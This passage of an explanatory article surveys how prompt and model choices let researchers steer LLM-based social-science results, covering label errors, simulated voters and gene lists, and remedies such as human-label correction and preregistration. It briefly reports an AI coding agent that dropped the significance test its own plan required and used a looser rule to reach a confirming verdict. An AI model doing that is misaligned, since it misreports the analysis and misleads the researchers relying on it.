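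Accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. One task was to identify whether children's essays about their future mentioned being a housewife. Some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 on this task but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The overall rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the result counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two analyses nearly agree. In about 40% of the wrong conclusions, the two estimates did not differ significantly. The rates also depend on the mix of hypotheses, over half of which came from splitting texts automatically by features such as keywords and length. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

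### Why a small average effect leaves room for selection

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. The task accounted for 21%, and whether the original analysis showed a significant difference accounted for 57%.

Wording may still matter. The calculation covered only two prompt features, whether the prompt included solved examples and whether it was brief or detailed, so it ignored differences between paraphrases. It also included label accuracy as a separate predictor, so any benefit a better prompt had through accuracy was attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. For the same model and task, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points in F1 on average. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variance in whether a conclusion was wrong.

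An average error rate is also a poor measure of what someone can achieve by choosing a prompt. Suppose five prompts each give a false positive on 20 of 100 hypotheses with no real effect. If they all fail on the same 20, a dishonest researcher gains nothing by choosing between them. If each fails on a different 20, the researcher can find a prompt that "confirms" any of the 100. In both cases, all five prompts have the same average error rate, so prompt choice explains none of the variance.

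In the real data, there was nearly always a combination of model and prompt that gave the wrong answer.

| Wrong result | Any of the 18 models | Only the seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant effect where there is one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant effect in the wrong direction | 68.1% | 19.9% |

These figures combine the choice of prompt with the choice of model, so they overstate the effect of rewording alone. GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 26.3% allows a rough estimate of that effect. If five prompts all gave false positives on the same hypotheses, choosing between them would not raise the rate. If their errors were independent, a researcher could produce a false positive for 1 − (1 − 0.263)⁵, or 78%, of the hypotheses without a real effect.

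### Simulated voters

When a model stands in for survey respondents, the prompt usually tells it what kind of person to answer as. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, tested how much choices like this affect the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans. They used three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. They varied the model, persona, question framing, tone, temperature and number of examples, and tested 600 of the 2,592 possible combinations.

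The gap had the same direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other questions, the choice of model mattered most. The simulated gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the real ones.

A researcher could therefore use simulated voters to learn fairly reliably which party leans which way, but not how far apart the parties are. Someone who deliberately selected a specification could still get a different result on direction, because on one question about one in six specifications did not follow the pattern.

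The persona can also greatly change the size of an effect. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) repeated an experiment on how the framing of a news story shifts opinion. The shift averaged 0.10 standard deviations in people and was 0.64 in a Qwen model given purely demographic personas. Personas based on underlying predispositions reduced the model's shift to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four to five times the human figure.

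Adjusting the prompt until the answers look more human may not solve this. According to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), changes that bring simulated answers closer to those of individual people can worsen the match with the overall distribution of people's answers.

### Selected genes

A result that stays the same on repetition can still depend on the prompt. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of 127 genes whose activity may have differed between two kinds of tissue sample from lung cancer patients. Riasat asked the models to pick the 20 genes most likely to truly differ, using two wordings of the prompt and running each ten times at temperature 0. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave almost identical lists, but changing the wording could change the list.

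| Model | Genes on both lists, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 |

The two prompts ask for different things, although Riasat calls them semantically equivalent. One tells the model to weigh the size of the difference and the statistical evidence together, while the other tells it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst would also produce two different lists, so Gemini's list may have changed because it followed the instructions.

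Claude's perfect consistency isn't evidence of quality either. On a nearly identical prompt, none of its genes matched the reference list, and on another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The study covers only one dataset, and its reference list ranks genes by statistical evidence alone, although the prompt asked for both criteria.

Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers, not whether the prompt expresses the criterion the researcher had in mind. The task here also didn't need a language model, since a spreadsheet can sort the table by either criterion.

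Changing the prompt can also change a model's interpretation of a text, even when a simple label stays the same. In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) asked GPT-5 about the purpose of one footnote in a 1975 article. It classified the citation as "supplementary" in all 30 runs. When Simons asked for deeper readings, adding example interpretations to the prompt changed which readings the model gave and sometimes led to strained ones.

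### Why the estimates differ

The results of these studies seem to conflict on how much the prompt matters because the studies measure different things. The figure of less than 1% is the average effect of two broad prompt features on the risk of a wrong conclusion. The 16% is how much question framing changes simulated answers on one topic, and framing affects real respondents too. The gene list comparison is between two different instructions.

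How much a change in prompt matters also depends on how close the result is to the threshold for significance. In the manifesto study, with 1,000 sentences per party, a difference must be at least about 4.3 points to be significant. A prompt that adds 2 points makes a 3-point difference significant but has no practical effect on a 15-point one. This is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' data, where false positives reached almost 70% when the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05.

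Small choices can also add up. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) collected 4,392 analyses that AI agents with different personas had produced from the same survey data on immigration and welfare. No single choice, such as the statistical method or the sample of countries, fully separated positive results from negative ones, because the sign depended on combinations of choices. Someone who controls several choices can therefore reverse the conclusion, even if each choice looks unimportant on average.

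A prompt can change a study's written conclusion while barely changing its numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that encouraged two coding agents to confirm a hypothesis barely changed their estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. In one run, that agent passed over the non-significant test its own plan required and relied on a looser rule. Anyone who lets an agent write up an analysis should compare its verdict with the original plan.

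### Correcting the labels with a human sample

One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts, use it to estimate the model's errors, and correct the result. In the second row of the manifesto table, the model's estimate is 5 points too high for the Conservative share and 1 point too low for the Labour share. Correcting these errors gives 40% for both parties, which removes the false difference between them.

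The correction makes the estimate less precise because the errors are uncertain. With 100 human labels per party, the standard error of the difference rises from 2.2 points to about 5. The margin of error is then about ±9 points, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 6 points. Using only the 200 human labels would give a standard error of about 7 points.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. A correction called confidence-driven inference, which directs human labelling to the texts the model probably got wrong, reduced them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections of this kind added up to 60 percentage points to the share of real effects that were missed.

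With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. This gives some support to Kosch and Feger's advice, at least for researchers who can obtain 1,000 expert labels. But with very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk.

Thomas and colleagues point out that correction does not prevent prompt hacking. A researcher can still try several prompts, correct the results of each and report the most convenient one. The method also relies on the human labels being right. Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest. For simulated respondents, the equivalent of human labels is a survey of real people, and the simulation was meant to avoid that expense.

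### Reporting every defensible prompt

Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of a study and report the full range of results. The number of versions grows quickly with the number of decisions. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a reanalysis of one earlier study involved 960 combinations of decisions.

The labelling itself can be cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 to have GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini label some 145,000 texts under several prompts, including requests for the models' confidence. It takes more effort to decide which versions of the prompt are reasonable and to interpret results that disagree.

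*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that comparing prompt variants only identifies the best of a limited, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can choose which checks to run and report, which brings back the original problem. Publishing the list of prompts before running any of them would reduce that problem.

Agreement between prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them may lead the model into the same error. Baumann and colleagues examined a stricter rule that counts a false positive only if at least two prompts produce it on the same model. Among the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 59.0% of the hypotheses without a real effect, compared with 69.7% when one prompt was enough.

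### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

In an ordinary preregistered study, researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust it to the results. This gives little protection when a language model produces the data, because the researcher can run the model privately first. Thomas and colleagues propose using a model that nobody can run yet:

1. Develop the prompt and the analysis on current models.
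2. Publish the full plan, including the prompt, the settings and the rules for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the plan on that model and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which there was no effect to find. In one, models labelled each of 100 peer reviews as AI-written or not, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt, temperature or number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

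| Test | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row is the strictest test because Thomas and colleagues published their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. In the wider analysis, at least 60% of hacks still failed when the researcher chose the configuration strategically, for example by picking the one with the strongest effect so far.

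The threshold for the food diaries was so low that many of the "hacks" were probably luck. Reaching 53 out of 100 is common when the true rate is 50%, and a statistically significant result would need 59. Of the 184 valid results on this task, 44 reached the threshold. If one model's results were unrelated to the next model's, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, which is close to the 73% observed. On the peer reviews, 23 of 197 valid results reached the threshold, so about 88% of hacks would fail to carry over by chance, but only 74% did. Some configurations evidently pushed successive models in the same direction.

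The method therefore works much like repeating an experiment on new data. It removes most lucky results but is less reliable when a prompt biases many models in the same way. It also can't correct an honest mistake, such as a prompt with a poor definition of "right-wing".

Someone starting on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of only 10 days for the next qualifying model. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. But researchers give up the choice of model, and the new one may not work with their prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave no usable results on the food diaries.

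Waiting for a newer model without publishing a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could be hacked with at least one configuration. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, although some registries block near-duplicates or make every plan public after a set period.

A study can use both preregistration, which limits the choice of prompt, and a sample of human labels, which helps correct the model's labels. In the manifesto example, the researcher would publish the prompt, the correction method and the number of sentences people will label, then run everything on the next model. The researcher would still need far more than 100 human labels per party to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 6 points.
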